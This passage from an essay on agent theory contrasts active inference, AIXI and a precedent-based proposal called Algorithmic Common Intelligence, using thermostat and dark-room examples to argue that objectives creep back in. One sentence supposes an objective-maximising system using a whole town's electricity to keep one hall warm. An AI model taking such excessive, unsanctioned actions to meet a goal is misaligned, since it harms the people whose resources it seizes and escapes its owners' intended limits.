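This reply rescues the theory, but only by making the expectation of being fed work as an objective. An animal that has been hungry in a dark room for a week has plenty of evidence that it will be hungry tomorrow, and a pure predictor would come to expect that. For the reply to work, the animal has to keep expecting food despite this evidence. Avoiding surprise relative to a fixed set of probabilities is mathematically the same as maximising a reward equal to the logarithm of those probabilities. In the thermostat's case, the penalty for a cold hall is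 6.6 bits. Poth and colleagues describe researchers who interpret the body's predictions as set points, like the thermostat's 18°, which regulation works to achieve.

Active inference puts perception and action into one formula, but the formula still contains two kinds of expectation. The system revises the first kind when they turn out wrong and acts to fulfil the second. The frost forecaster has only the first kind, so it can predict frost extremely well without ever doing anything about it.

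### Predicting the right thing to do

A proposal called Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI) tries to do without objectives. It defines intelligence as acting in new situations as in past examples of right conduct, much as a common-law court follows precedent. If A is a record of right conduct and B is a possible continuation, ACI sets the probability that B is right equal to the probability that Solomonoff induction assigns to B following A.

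AIXI needs a planner and a reward as well as a predictor, but ACI needs only a predictor. It leaves the dark room because its experience and that of its ancestors include many cases of leaving such rooms and none of starving to death in one, since any that starved could not pass on a record of it. ACI's supporters expect it to be safer than an agent that maximises an objective. For example, using a whole town's electricity to keep one hall warm might score well by some objective, but would be a very unlikely continuation of how people have heated their homes so far.

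That is attractive, but it depends on having examples that resemble the new situation. Somebody also has to decide which examples are right, whereas for animals, survival filters out the bad ones. If the house's records include a week when the owner was away and the pipes froze, ACI will count that week as good conduct unless someone removes it. Whoever removes it is applying an objective, even if they never write it down.

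ACI may also fail to avoid goals even once it has its examples. Naming a goal is often the shortest way to describe what an agent does, as it was for the robot that took the shortest route to the door. If "keep the hall warm as cheaply as possible" is the shortest description of the owner's behaviour, Solomonoff induction will give it a lot of weight, and a system that acts on its predictions will heat the house much as if someone had given it that goal.
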